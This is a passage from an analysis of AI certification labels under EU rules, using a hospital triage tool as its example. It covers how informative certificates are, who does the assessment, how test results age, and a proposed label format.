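A pass-or-fail certificate looks the same on a strong system and on a weak one that has passed. Users can learn from it only if auditors reject weak systems. The chance that a certified system is strong is calculated in the same way as the chance that a flagged email is phishing.

Suppose half of all triage tools are strong, meaning they resist attack well. If auditors certify 90% of the strong tools and 80% of the weak ones, 53% of certified tools are strong, barely more than the 50% among all tools. If they still certify 90% of the strong tools but only 10% of the weak ones, 90% of certified tools are strong. If they certify strong and weak tools at the same rate, the certificate carries no information about resistance to attack, however much people trust it.

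A label that raises trust equally in both kinds of system does not help nurses tell right outputs from wrong ones, and it gives nurses with a weak tool a reason to skip the check that would expose an attack. A missing label is also ambiguous because, as Scharowski and colleagues point out, users cannot tell whether the system failed an audit or never had one.

### The case for certificates, and how they age

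The best argument for certificates is that users cannot test for themselves whether a system resists attack. A nurse cannot run test attacks on a triage tool, and few hospitals employ anyone who could. An auditor can examine the model and its training data in confidence, and many buyers can share the cost. If a thorough test costs €50,000 and 500 hospitals rely on it, each hospital's share is €100.

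Certification can also protect people who have never heard of it. If regulators use it to keep weak tools off the market, patients are safer whether or not nurses trust the certificate.

How much protection this gives depends on who does the assessment. In the survey by Scharowski and colleagues, 86% of participants wanted a government body or a non-governmental organisation to award the label, and only 5% named a company. Yet according to the amending regulation, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems for which outside assessment bodies have a role. Providers of other Annex III systems assess their own systems, unless product law requires more, as it may for a triage tool that is also a medical device.

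Some systems can also meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, if their declaration of conformity covers those requirements. A buyer would have to read the declaration to learn how the provider dealt with poisoning or altered inputs. Conformity is a minimum, so a tool that barely passes carries the same mark as one that far exceeds the requirements.

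Test results also go out of date. WIK's *Trust in data processing* describes seals as confirming that a product met the criteria on a specific date. The Digital Trust Label lasts three years, with two audits in that time. Suppose that 90% of newly certified triage tools are strong, and that each year new attacks defeat a fifth of the tools that are still strong. After three years, only 46% would be strong, a smaller share than in the whole market at the start. Repeating the original test would not reveal this, because the tools would still pass it, so the auditors would have to add the new attacks.

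### What an informative label would show

A more useful label would report what the testers did and found. For the triage tool, it might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 4.2, adult patients, readings from wireless monitors |
| Attacks tested | Altered readings. Finds 94% of urgent patients after changes of up to 10%, and 58% after changes of up to 20% |
| Attacks not tested | Poisoned training data |
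| Tester and date | Independent laboratory, March 2028 |
| Valid until | March 2029, or earlier if the model changes or the laboratory withdraws the label |

The row for untested attacks may be the most valuable, because a buyer could otherwise assume the certificate covers everything. The version number matters because an update can make a model easier to attack.

All this is too much for a nurse with a patient waiting. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found in interviews that AI labels involve a trade-off between simplicity and complexity. The hospital could avoid much of this trade-off by giving the full label to the people who buy and oversee the tool, and giving the nurse only the ticket-number instruction and the label's current status.

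If another hospital suffers an attack, the laboratory should be able to suspend the label the same day, and the nurse's screen should show the suspension and what to do instead. A printed seal or a logo on the provider's website cannot do this. The screen should fetch the label's status from the laboratory's own register, because someone who had compromised the tool could keep a valid label on display. The register would also need strong protection, because an attacker who could forge a suspension could make every hospital abandon a sound tool at once.
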